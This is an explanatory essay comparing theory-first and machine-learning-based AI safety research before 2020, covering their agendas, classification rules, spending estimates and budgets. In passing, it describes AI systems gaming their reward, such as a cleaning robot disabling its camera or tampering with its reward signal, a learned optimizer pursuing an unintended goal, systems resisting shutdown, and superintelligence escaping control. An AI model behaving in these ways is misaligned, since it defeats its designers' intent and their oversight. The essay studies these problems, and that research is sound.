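# Theory-first and machine-learning-based AI safety research before 2020: how their funding, staff, citations and influence compare

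## What were the two kinds of AI safety research before 2020?

AI safety is the study of how to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Some of this work concerns governments, companies and law. Technical research concerns how to build systems that do what their makers intended, even in situations the makers didn't foresee. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) makes a similar distinction. It separates strategic risks, which depend on how influential people and institutions react to powerful AI, from misalignment risks, which depend on whether AI systems reliably do what people want. Dewey ran grants in this area for Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). Technical safety research mostly addresses misalignment.

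Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* repeats a standard illustration from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI that manages a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that exact accident unlikely but used it as a simplified picture of a more general failure, in which programmers give an AI the wrong goal and it pursues that goal exactly as written.

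Between 2014 and 2019, researchers approached AI safety in two broad ways. Theory-first work starts from mathematical or conceptual models of idealised agents, regardless of how real systems might be built. An agent here is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. ML-grounded work studies machine-learning systems and tests ideas on them. Most of it concerns deep learning, in which a program learns from data by adjusting many layers of numerical weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, was the centre of theory-first work, while ML-grounded work was done mainly at OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain and a few universities. Some people and papers are hard to place, but each kind has a clear example.

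### Theory-first work: reasoning about facts not yet computed

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's programme. According to a later update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute gave the paper its current title in July 2016 to distinguish this programme from a machine learning programme it planned to pursue in parallel.

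Soares and Fallenstein chose six topics: how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, what makes a decision good, how to reason about logical facts with limited computing time, how to trust a successor more intelligent than oneself, how to build a system that lets people correct it, and how to teach a system what people value. They wanted problems that researchers could start making progress on immediately, that few others worked on, that would help people build safe systems and not merely clever ones, and that nobody could safely leave for a future AI to solve. For example, they left out program verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) because an active community already studied it, even though they thought it crucial. As Issawiki's *Agent foundations* points out, MIRI at first used that name for all six topics, although the ones on logic,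 decisions and self-reference set the programme apart.

Soares and Fallenstein based their case for theory on the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, since no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 the engineer Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to set out the possible continuations as a tree and search back through it. The full tree is far too large to build, but from then on programmers knew what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence before anyone built it.

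Research on logical uncertainty is an example of such work. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains the problem with the digits of pi. You can know exactly which program a computer is running, one that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and still not know what it will print. To find out how a coin landed you would have to look, but here you only need more time to calculate.

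Standard probability theory cannot represent this state of mind. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is in fact a 7. In logic, every statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument makes the reasoner certain of that. The theory therefore allows only a probability of 0 or 1, whereas a sensible person would say 10 per cent before calculating the digit. Soares and Fallenstein thought this was a safety problem because any system that predicts what a plan or a piece of software will do reasons under this kind of uncertainty, which game theory and standard probability theory both assume does not exist.

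Garrabrant and colleagues answered with an imaginary stock market. Their algorithm sets a price between zero and one dollar on every sentence of a formal language and revises the prices daily. A share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50 per cent. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves theorems. The algorithm counts as reasoning well if no trader with an efficiently computable (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

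Suppose the algorithm kept pricing "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents, for one large n after another. A trader could sell those shares, pay out a dollar about one time in ten, and make about 40 cents a share indefinitely. Prices that pass the test can't allow this, so they settle near 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that passes the test and proved that passing it implies many other desirable properties. In the shorter *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), they emphasize that such a reasoner strongly trusts its own reasoning, which bears on the agenda's question about successors.

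They acknowledged that the algorithm uses its resources badly, does not choose what to reason about, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. They called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Their argument consists of a definition, a construction and some sixty pages of proofs, with no experiments.

### ML-grounded work: keeping a trained system from gaming its reward

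*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and four colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, started from existing AI systems. It covered accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of real AI systems, and focused on problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately.

Amodei and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans an office. It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to the mess (a side effect). It might throw out somebody's phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody has time to check every decision (scalable oversight). It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or keep a habit that was harmless on the factory floor where it trained but isn't in an office (distributional shift). It might also collect its reward without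 doing its job (reward hacking).

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning these researchers mainly had in mind, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. The designer writes the reward as a stand-in for what she wants, but the program learns only from the reward. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera. A robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make messes to clean. If the designer notices that clean offices use a lot of bleach and rewards bleach use, the robot can pour bleach down the drain.

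Amodei and colleagues traced these cases to general causes rather than to careless designers. A robot sees only part of the office, so a reward that depends on what it sees may not match the actual state of the office. A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions often stops tracking it once a system optimises hard for the measure; economists call this Goodhart's law. Complicated programs contain bugs, and the more strategies a system has available, the more likely one of them is to exploit a bug in the reward. The reward also has to be implemented in physical hardware, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, which a capable enough system could tamper with.

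"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also lists partial remedies for reward hacking and notes weaknesses in several of them. Capping the reward rules out strategies with enormous payoffs, but a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could still earn the full capped reward by turning off its camera. Combining several reward measures makes them harder to fool, unless the same trick works on all of them. Designers could also plant a deliberate loophole as a trip wire and halt any system that uses it, though a very capable system might recognise the trap.

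Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment with better versions of the "delusion box", a feature of a simulated world that lets a learning program distort its own inputs so that it appears to be doing well. Researchers can attach such a box to any reinforcement-learning task. The goal would be a training method that keeps the program on the real task despite the box, and that works across many environments. Amodei and colleagues did not run this or the other experiments they suggested, so their paper, like MIRI's agenda, is a plan of work. Unlike MIRI's agenda, it is a plan that a graduate student with a simulator could start on immediately.

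### What divided them

Both documents mention a search program that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. It was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but it produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing can never be enough when the stakes are high, because a system may pass its tests for a reason that nobody has guessed and that doesn't hold elsewhere. They argued that people also need a formal account of why the system should work. Amodei and colleagues listed the radio among many examples of reward hacking. They saw it as a sign of a general problem that deserved more experiments, since most existing work on it was theoretical.

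The main disagreement was over how far experience with present systems carries over to much more capable ones. Soares and Fallenstein had no such advanced systems to study, and they held that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can be fatal. They admitted that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant. Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligence led to needless speculation, and that work on practical problems in modern machine learning would help with both near and distant risks. They described MIRI's studies as proceeding "at a more philosophical level". The two sides differed more in method than in subject matter. Both discussed how to limit a system's impact on its surroundings and how to keep it from resisting shutdown, and MIRI saw "a fair bit of overlap" between *Concrete Problems* and its own agendas.

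Donors faced the same disagreement when choosing what to fund. The 2018 edition of an annual guide for donors to the field described it as a disagreement between near and far. Under the guide's description, a donor who expected advanced AI to grow out of present machine learning, and who thought only work on present systems provides any feedback, should fund work on making those systems safer, in the manner of *Concrete Problems*, and would lean towards the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. A donor who preferred direct reasoning about the problems of superintelligent AI that ordinary research will not solve along the way would lean towards MIRI. The guide's author was not sure how to value one against the other. Strictly, near and far describe which systems a researcher worries about, whereas theory-first and ML-grounded describe how she works. The two divisions usually coincide,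 but a researcher can run experiments today because she is worried about systems that are decades away.

### From two institutes to a field

Before 2014 donors had hardly any such choice. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates MIRI to 2000, when it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford to 2005. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), these two still did almost all the field's work in 2014. FHI worked mainly on broad strategic questions, and MIRI's agenda included little on deep learning. AI Impacts counted only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce the risk from superintelligence, but machine-learning researchers already had a sizeable literature on robustness and safe exploration, which Amodei and colleagues reviewed at length.

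In 2014 Bostrom, who directed FHI, published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control. Early in 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a year-old non-profit, called for research proposals in the first round of a $10 million programme funded by Elon Musk. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* lists a further $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy regarded the round as the field's first formal call for proposals. The winning projects included some on economics and autonomous weapons as well as some on aligning AI with human values. OpenAI opened the same year, backed by Musk and Sam Altman. CHAI opened and *Concrete Problems* appeared in 2016. By the end of that year AI Impacts counted more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes. Several leading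 researchers had by then left MIRI, FHI and FLI for DeepMind and OpenAI, and most of DeepMind's new safety staff had arrived in the last weeks of the year.

In *The AI Safety Landscape*, Peter (2016), an investor who blogged about the field, recalled that two and a half years earlier Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, could complain with some plausibility that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on the existential risks of AI. By 2016, one of MIRI's talks at an effective altruism conference was hard to tell from a talk by a mainstream AI researcher. Peter thought that *Superintelligence* had set off much of this change. He may be right, but Musk's money and a run of successes in deep learning arrived within a year or two of the book, so the dates alone cannot separate their effects.

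### Four meanings of "weight"

Either kind of research could carry weight in these years through its inputs, its outputs, the attention it received or its agenda-setting influence. Inputs are the money and staff that go into research, and outputs are the papers and posts that come out of it. Attention is the citations and places on reading lists that those outputs receive. These three are kinds of size, but agenda-setting influence is the power to determine which problems other researchers take up, and in what terms.

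In this invented example of how they can differ, a field consists of two groups, the Harbour Lab and the Hill Institute, with these figures for one year.

| Invented figures | Harbour Lab | Hill Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 | 4 |
| Budget | $6 million | $500,000 |
| Papers and posts | 10 | 16 |
| Citations of that work | 400 | 90 |
| Works on a problem that the other group first posed | 7 | 1 |

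Harbour has twelve times Hill's budget and more than four times as many citations, but Hill has produced more papers and posts. Seven of Harbour's ten papers address questions that someone at Hill came up with, and a student who joined Harbour would be working on Hill's problems but might not know it.

Each measure can mislead in the real field too. AI Impacts noted that when a researcher moved from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI, its estimate of that person's cost rose roughly tenfold, whether or not the value of their work changed. Near the end of 2018, MIRI began keeping its results private by default, so a count of its papers after that date is a poor measure of how much research its staff did. Citation counts give equal weight to a paper that builds on an idea and a paper that dismisses it.

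The bottom row of the table is the hardest to fill in for any actual group, because someone has to read the papers and judge where each problem came from. For example, Amodei and colleagues credited MIRI with having studied reward tampering, but they also cited Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and other theorists on it. A deep-learning researcher who took up the problem in 2017 could have got it from any of them.

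## Which people, groups and papers belong on which side?

Comparing the two kinds of research requires a rule for sorting the work, and the choice of rule can change the numbers a great deal. The simplest rule is to sort by employer, counting everything from MIRI as theory-first and everything from the companies and university groups as ML-grounded.

Sorting by employer counts donations to MIRI in autumn 2016 entirely as theory-first funding, although they paid for both kinds of research. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the institute planned to spend about half its time on a new agenda about machine-learning systems and the other half on agent foundations. In a strategy update nine days later, MIRI (2016) named five researchers for the new agenda and at least six for agent foundations.

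### Method and assumed system

The definitions of theory-first and ML-grounded research each combine two criteria. The first is whether the work relies on proof and argument or on experiment. The second is whether it assumes only an agent that pursues a goal, or specifically a trained neural network.

MIRI used both questions to explain how its agendas differed. It said agent foundations made no assumptions about when or how people will develop advanced AI, and expected the newer agenda to help more if advanced AI arrives fairly soon and develops from the machine learning of the time. It contrasted both agendas with *Concrete Problems*, which focuses on empirical study. The two questions give four cells, with a typical piece of work in each.

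| | Any agent that pursues a goal | A trained network |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof and argument** | Proving what a perfect reasoner would believe about the digits of pi | Arguing about what goals a network might acquire in training |
| **Experiment** | Simulating a robot that infers a person's goals by explicit calculation | Testing whether an image classifier still works on blurred photographs |

The clearest theory-first work belongs in the top left cell and the clearest ML-grounded work in the bottom right. Work in the other two cells fits neither definition well.

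### Theory from machine-learning groups

Sorted by employer, CHAI belongs on the ML-grounded side, but one of its central ideas, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), began as game theory. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from her behavior, assuming she pursues her goals as well as possible. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two flaws in using this method to give robots human values. First, the robot could adopt the person's goals as its own, so that watching someone make coffee every morning would lead it to want coffee itself. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot poorly, because she never shows it where the spare coffee is.

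They defined a game between a person and a robot instead. Both players earn the person's reward, but only the person knows what she values. In their example, the two make paperclips and staples. θ is the weight she puts on paperclips, so *p* paperclips and *q* staples are worth θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q* to her. She makes two items in any mix while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

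Suppose she values a paperclip at θ = 0.49 and a staple at 1 − θ = 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so she would make two staples if she ignored the robot. The robot would then conclude that she likes staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In general, the total is worth 92(1 − θ) if she makes two staples and 51 if she makes one of each, so she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An expert who thought only of her own output would do this only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this case to prove that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects them.

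They also ran experiments in a simulated grid, where a person steered a robot along a path and the robot inferred from the path which squares she valued. Over 500 randomly drawn sets of values, paths chosen to teach the robot beat expert paths on every measure. The robot used an established statistical method, without a neural network. Later work took the same approach. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to solve the game with exponentially less computation and without assuming that the person is rational.

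CIRL therefore counts as ML-grounded by employer, theory-first by the kind of AI system it assumes, and mixed by method. Theory-first is the better label because its theorems don't depend on its simulations.

DeepMind, best known for deep learning, poses the same problem. In 2019 Tom Everitt and colleagues there published several papers that used causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram has points for the agent's decision, facts about the world, and the agent's reward, with arrows from causes to effects. If a chain of arrows runs from the decision through some fact to the reward, the agent may gain by changing that fact. For the office-cleaning robot, one chain runs from its actions to the mess, then to the camera image, then to the reward. Another arrow runs straight from its actions to the camera image, so it might gain by switching the camera off.

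*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* separates what an agent would want to observe from what it would want to control. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* redraws other researchers' proposals, including CIRL, in this notation. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Marcus Hutter use the diagrams to analyse agents that interfere with their own reward, with a toy grid world as illustration. These papers look ML-grounded only because of the researchers' employer, since the diagrams apply to any agent that maximises a reward, however it is built.

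### Arguments about trained systems

MIRI's 2016 agenda has the opposite problem. When MIRI (2016) announced it, they asked what would follow if techniques like present-day machine learning produced artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) then surveyed eight open problems.

An old parable illustrates one of these problems. A neural network was trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but all the Soviet tanks in its training photographs stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so it learned only to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and would ask a person for help. They acknowledged that *Concrete Problems* described the same challenge under another name. A researcher who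 solved it could accurately describe the result as a contribution to either agenda.

Unlike *Concrete Problems*, Taylor and colleagues sought guarantees that a system would eventually make no significant mistakes. They rejected the level of assurance offered by a statistical method that gives a correct set of answers about 95 per cent of the time, because a single error could be very costly. Their agenda is theory-first when sorted by employer or method, but it belongs with machine learning when sorted by the kind of system assumed, because it is about trained systems.

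*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the hardest paper to place. It examines when a trained network might pursue a goal of its own. Training searches for a network that scores well on an objective that programmers choose. That network might itself run a search, for example through possible plans, and rank them by some other objective. The paper's term for such a network is a mesa-optimizer.

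"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) gives a toy example in which programmers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things. In a new maze with blue doors, an agent that seeks red things would skilfully go to the wrong place. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger explained that watching the agent during training can't settle which goal it has, because both goals produce the same behaviour there. To predict how it will act elsewhere, researchers have to ask what kinds of internal structure training favours. The paper addresses this question by reasoning about networks, without testing any.

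*Risks from Learned Optimization* also has mixed origins. It credits MIRI with supporting the research. The 2019 edition of the annual guide for donors listed it under MIRI, noted co-authors from FHI and OpenAI, and tagged it "Agent Foundations". Hubinger had interned at OpenAI under Paul Christiano and was a MIRI research fellow by the time of the interview. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2019), mentioned earlier versions of the paper's concern by Yudkowsky, from MIRI, and Christiano, from OpenAI. The paper studies machine-learning systems, as ML-based research does, but reasons about them as theory-first research does.

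Christiano is as hard to classify as the paper. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and MIRI thanked him and Yudkowsky for many of the initial ideas in its machine-learning agenda. His best-known proposal, amplification, also moves between categories as people work on it. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with the stronger assistant. The hope is that people will only have to judge steps they understand.

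Christiano first presented amplification as an argument about trained systems. Ought, a San Francisco non-profit founded in 2018, tested the idea of splitting up questions by using human volunteers in place of AI. It also ran an ordinary machine-learning experiment with the language model GPT-2 in the volunteers' place. It makes more sense to sort each study of amplification separately than to give the idea one label.

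### Which papers count as safety research at all?

A paper has to be about AI safety before it can belong to either side. The field's main bibliographic database, which covers 2016 to 2020 most fully, includes a paper only if it is directly motivated by the challenge of ensuring good outcomes from transformative AI (TAI) and says something substantive about that challenge. TAI means AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. The paper need not mention TAI, because some researchers work in places where that would seem odd, but the compilers exclude it if somebody would probably have written it even without concern about TAI. It must also address researchers rather than the public and pass a low bar for seriousness.

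Under this rule, the compilers include theory-first papers almost automatically but often have to judge the motive behind ML-grounded ones. They generally include work on the foundations of decision theory for AGI, since few people would do it for any other reason. They generally exclude work on the safety of self-driving cars, and are wary of adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier), because commercial and near-term concerns explain most such work.

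A machine-learning researcher who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* objected to the results. The database's list of highly cited papers included *AugMix* (2019), a method for making image classifiers more robust by training them on several distorted and blended versions of each picture and penalising them when their answers differ between versions. The list left out *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which had the same first author and four times as many citations. That paper introduced standard tests of how classifiers cope with everyday image damage, and found that relative robustness had barely improved over several years even as classifiers got better.

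The objector thought the main difference was affiliation, since *AugMix* had co-authors at DeepMind and the other paper did not. He argued that this bias would hurt junior PhD students most. He also noted that the database included a fairly full set of DeepMind's robustness papers, but not the work by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that some of them followed up on. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, as he had co-written some of the verification research in question.

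One of the compilers replied that the bias was towards safety-focused organisations of any size. The compilers found papers mainly by writing to those organisations and reading the reference lists of reviews, and had no easy way to track independent researchers. He added the missing papers for the time being, but thought the papers by Hendrycks were borderline and that he would now leave them out, along with most of DeepMind's papers on robustness. He preferred to resolve inconsistencies by dropping papers rather than adding them.

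The objector was right about the inconsistency, because a test for image classifiers is no more relevant to TAI safety when somebody at DeepMind helped to write it. Dropping both papers is at least consistent, but nobody can observe a world without concern about TAI, so the rule depends on guesses about why people wrote things. The rule can also exclude work because it succeeded. As the objector noted, if a few people at MIRI had worked on verifying neural networks and other academics had ignored them, their papers would probably have passed. Wong and Kolter's work was at risk of being excluded partly because it had attracted many other researchers. The compiler accepted that the hypothetical MIRI papers should then fail too. He was open to including notable early work in a productive line of research, but said that as a layman he couldn't tell which work was notable.

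The compiler's rule, if he applies it evenly, is better for finding out who was worried about TAI, and the objector's is better for finding out which research was useful to the field. A comparison of theory-first and ML-grounded work should report its totals with and without the borderline papers, because nearly all of them are on the ML-grounded side and a few have enough citations to change the result.

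A stricter boundary changes the counts even more. A later project used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three large machine-learning conferences by its title and abstract. It labelled only nine of the 2,701 papers accepted in 2019 as AI safety, whereas the database holds 92 formal technical papers for that year. Much of the gap comes from work that never appeared at those conferences, so counting only conference papers would miss a large part of the theory-first side.

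### Twelve works sorted three ways

The table below shows how much the choice of rule matters, using twelve works that the 2019 donors' guide listed under MIRI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI. Five of them are *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the three papers on causal influence diagrams, and Christiano's *What failure looks like*, an essay on how badly aimed machine learning could gradually go wrong.

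The other MIRI paper, Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proves that a learner can avoid irreversible mistakes if a person steps in at the right moments. Of CHAI's papers, Lawrence Chan's *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* analyses a robot that helps someone who is still learning what they like. Alexander Turner's *Conservative Agency* tests a way to stop agents from doing irreversible damage. In Rohin Shah's paper, a system learns people's biases and goals together, and in Micah Carroll's, agents learn to cooperate with people.

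Jonathan Uesato's DeepMind paper *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* searches trained agents for rare catastrophic failures. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell's OpenAI paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that researchers who train AI on human judgements need to understand those judgements better.

| Work (2019) | Listed under | Method | Assumed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | MIRI | Argument | Trained network |
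| Kosoy | MIRI | Proof | Any agent |
| Chan and colleagues | CHAI | Proof | Any agent |
| Turner and colleagues | CHAI | Experiment | Any agent |
| Shah and colleagues | CHAI | Experiment | Trained network |
| Carroll and colleagues | CHAI | Experiment | Trained network |
| Everitt and colleagues, *Agent Incentives* | DeepMind | Proof | Any agent |
| Everitt and colleagues, *Safety Frameworks* | DeepMind | Argument | Any agent |
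| Everitt and Hutter | DeepMind | Argument | Any agent |
| Uesato and colleagues | DeepMind | Experiment | Trained network |
| Christiano | OpenAI | Argument | Trained network |
| Irving and Askell | OpenAI | Argument | Trained network |

Two of the twelve works (17 per cent) are theory-first if sorted by employer, six (50 per cent) if sorted by the kind of system they assume, and eight (67 per cent) if sorted by method. Five are theory-first by both system and method, three are ML-grounded by both, and four are split. The employer figure also depends on how joint papers are counted. If credit for Hubinger and colleagues' paper is divided equally between MIRI, FHI and OpenAI, MIRI's share falls from 17 to 11 per cent.

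These twelve works were deliberately chosen as a mixture, so the percentages don't represent the field as a whole. They do show that sorting by employer can hide theory done inside machine-learning organisations. Budgets and staff lists are usually reported by organisation, so a comparison of money or staff almost has to sort by employer and treat MIRI as mostly theory-first. A comparison of papers can sort by method and by the kind of system each paper assumes, and can report separately on works that fit neither side.

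### Would two people sort them the same way?

Some of the labels in the table are open to dispute. Chan and colleagues' paper includes simulations, and Everitt and Hutter's includes a toy grid world, so another reader might call both experimental. If a second coder sorted the twelve works by method and disagreed only about those two, the results would be as follows.

| | Second coder: proof or argument | Second coder: experiment |
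|---|---|---|
| **First coder: proof or argument** | 6 | 2 |
| **First coder: experiment** | 0 | 4 |

The coders agree on 10 works out of 12, or 83 per cent. But two people who sorted at random would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

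κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The first coder puts 8 of the 12 works under proof or argument, and the second puts 6 there. By chance, both would choose that label for 8/12 × 6/12, or 33 per cent, of the works, and both would choose experiment for 4/12 × 6/12, or 17 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 50 per cent. Observed agreement is 0.83, so kappa is (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

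The correction for chance matters most when nearly all the works fall on one side. Suppose each coder calls 11 of the 12 works ML-grounded and one theory-first, but they choose different works as theory-first. They again agree on 10 of the 12, but chance alone would now produce about 85 per cent agreement, so kappa is about −0.09. Despite their high raw agreement, the coders have shown no ability to identify theory-first work.

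Twelve works are too few for a reliable estimate. If the second coder in the original example moved one more work from argument to experiment, kappa would drop from 0.67 to 0.53. A real study would need many more papers, and the coders would have to label them independently before discussing disagreements. Even a high kappa would show only that they applied the rule consistently. Two coders who sorted works only by institution could reach a kappa of 1 and still misclassify all of Everitt's diagrams.

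## How was the money divided?

The fullest estimates of spending in the early years come from AI Impacts, which in February 2017 published figures for 2014 to 2016 and a forecast for 2017. The estimates cover projects that described themselves as AI safety work or that people in the field recognised as such. For organisations that also worked on other subjects, they include only part of the budget, based on the mix of projects.

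Where possible, the figures count money in the year when people did the work. This matters most for universities, which got most of their safety funding from the grants that FLI awarded in 2015. AI Impacts assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37 per cent of the money in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later, because a grant can take months to pass through a university's administration.

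Companies did not publish safety budgets, so AI Impacts estimated their spending. It talked to some company researchers and to people outside the companies about how much time individuals spent on safety, then multiplied the total by $300,000 per full-time researcher, a figure that included overheads and computing. It called the results very rough.

| Estimated spending, $ millions | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
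|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research, universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research, companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research, non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

The headline forecast for 2017 was higher, at $10.5 million, mostly because AI Impacts assumed $1 million for rationality training. The table includes nothing for rationality training that year because the main provider had not published its finances.

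MIRI was the only non-profit that AI Impacts credited with technical research, so the non-profit row is a good guide to theory-first spending. Non-profits accounted for all technical spending in 2014, 70 per cent in 2015 and 39 per cent in 2016. MIRI grew throughout, but the rest of the field grew faster.

AI Impacts counted only explicit AI safety work, so the table shows how quickly money for that work reached machine-learning groups. Those groups may have done other relevant work before then.

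In 2016 MIRI spent $1.75 million, more than any other technical group and 38 per cent of all technical spending. Universities spent $1.22 million and companies $1.60 million.

### How firm is the 2016 comparison?

The $1.60 million figure for companies is the least certain. It would pay for about 5.3 full-time researchers at $300,000 each. If each cost $100,000 instead, companies would have spent $0.53 million. Universities and companies together would then have spent $1.75 million, the same as MIRI, and MIRI's share of technical spending would rise to 49 per cent.

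A figure of $100,000 per company researcher is too low for a fair comparison, because MIRI's budget came to $250,000 for each of its seven research fellows once support staff and offices are included. At $250,000 per researcher, the companies spent $1.33 million and MIRI's share is 40 per cent. But the company total could be too high if it includes a full year's cost for DeepMind's safety researchers, most of whom arrived late in the year.

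The university figure has a different problem, because some of that research was theory-first. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced $7 million for 37 teams, while its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the awards at $6.5 million. Under the spending schedule above, between $2.4 million and $2.6 million of that money was for 2016. At most about half of this can have gone to technical research at universities. Nick Bostrom's award, for instance, paid for work on strategy, and Katja Grace's paid for a project on when AI might be able to do almost everything people do.

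The clearest theory-first grant went to Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote MIRI's agenda, but it supported work at MIRI and so doesn't belong in the university row. Other projects are harder to sort. Researchers at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, proposed studying how to check that a system that keeps improving itself stays benevolent. That is a typical theory-first question, but they criticised formal proofs for relying on idealised assumptions about the world. Stuart Russell, who later founded CHAI, received about $340,000, and his group's best-known theory, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is game theory.

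Counting Russell's whole grant as theory-first would reclassify about $126,000 of 2016 spending and raise the theory-first share from 38 to 40 per cent. For theory-first work to reach half of all technical spending, about $580,000 would have to be reclassified, nearly half the university total. Over the life of the grants, that is almost $1.6 million, or between four and five awards as large as Russell's. Most of the known winners worked on strategy, ethics or machine learning, so theory-first work probably received less than half of technical spending.

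A correction in the other direction is at least as large, because MIRI planned to spend about half its time on its machine-learning agenda. Counting half of its budget for the year as machine-learning-based research lowers the theory-first share to 19 per cent.

| Assumption about 2016 | Theory-first share of technical spending |
|---|---|
| As published, with all of MIRI counted as theory-first | 38% |
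| Company researchers cost $250,000 each | 40% |
| Company researchers cost $100,000 each | 49% |
| Half of university research was theory-first | 51% |
| Both of the two previous changes | 66% |
| Half of MIRI's work was ML-grounded | 19% |

Theory-first work is ahead only in the fourth and fifth rows, and both depend on there being more theory in the universities than the known awards suggest. The figure in the last row is too low, because MIRI had hardly started on its second agenda in 2016 and approached it with proof and argument anyway. The published 38 per cent is a reasonable middle estimate.

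### Budgets in 2018 and 2019

AI Impacts' table ends before the field grew fastest. The best source for later years is the annual guide for donors, whose author asked organisations what they spent. Three technical groups gave figures for both 2018 and 2019.

| Spending, $ millions | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 3.75 | 6.0 |
| CHAI | 1.45 | 2.0 |
| Ought | 0.5 | 1.0 |

At the end of 2018, MIRI expected to spend between $4.4 million and $5.5 million in 2019. A year later, MIRI (2019) put the total at around $6 million. After the guide came out, MIRI's chief operating officer commented that spending would be below $6 million but definitely above $5.5 million. He attributed most of the growth in spending since 2017 to a doubling of staff. The total excluded AI Impacts, a project under MIRI with its own restricted funds.

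The correction makes little difference to the comparison. MIRI accounted for 66 per cent of the three groups' spending in 2018. Its share in 2019 was 67 per cent if it spent $6 million and 65 per cent if it spent $5.5 million.

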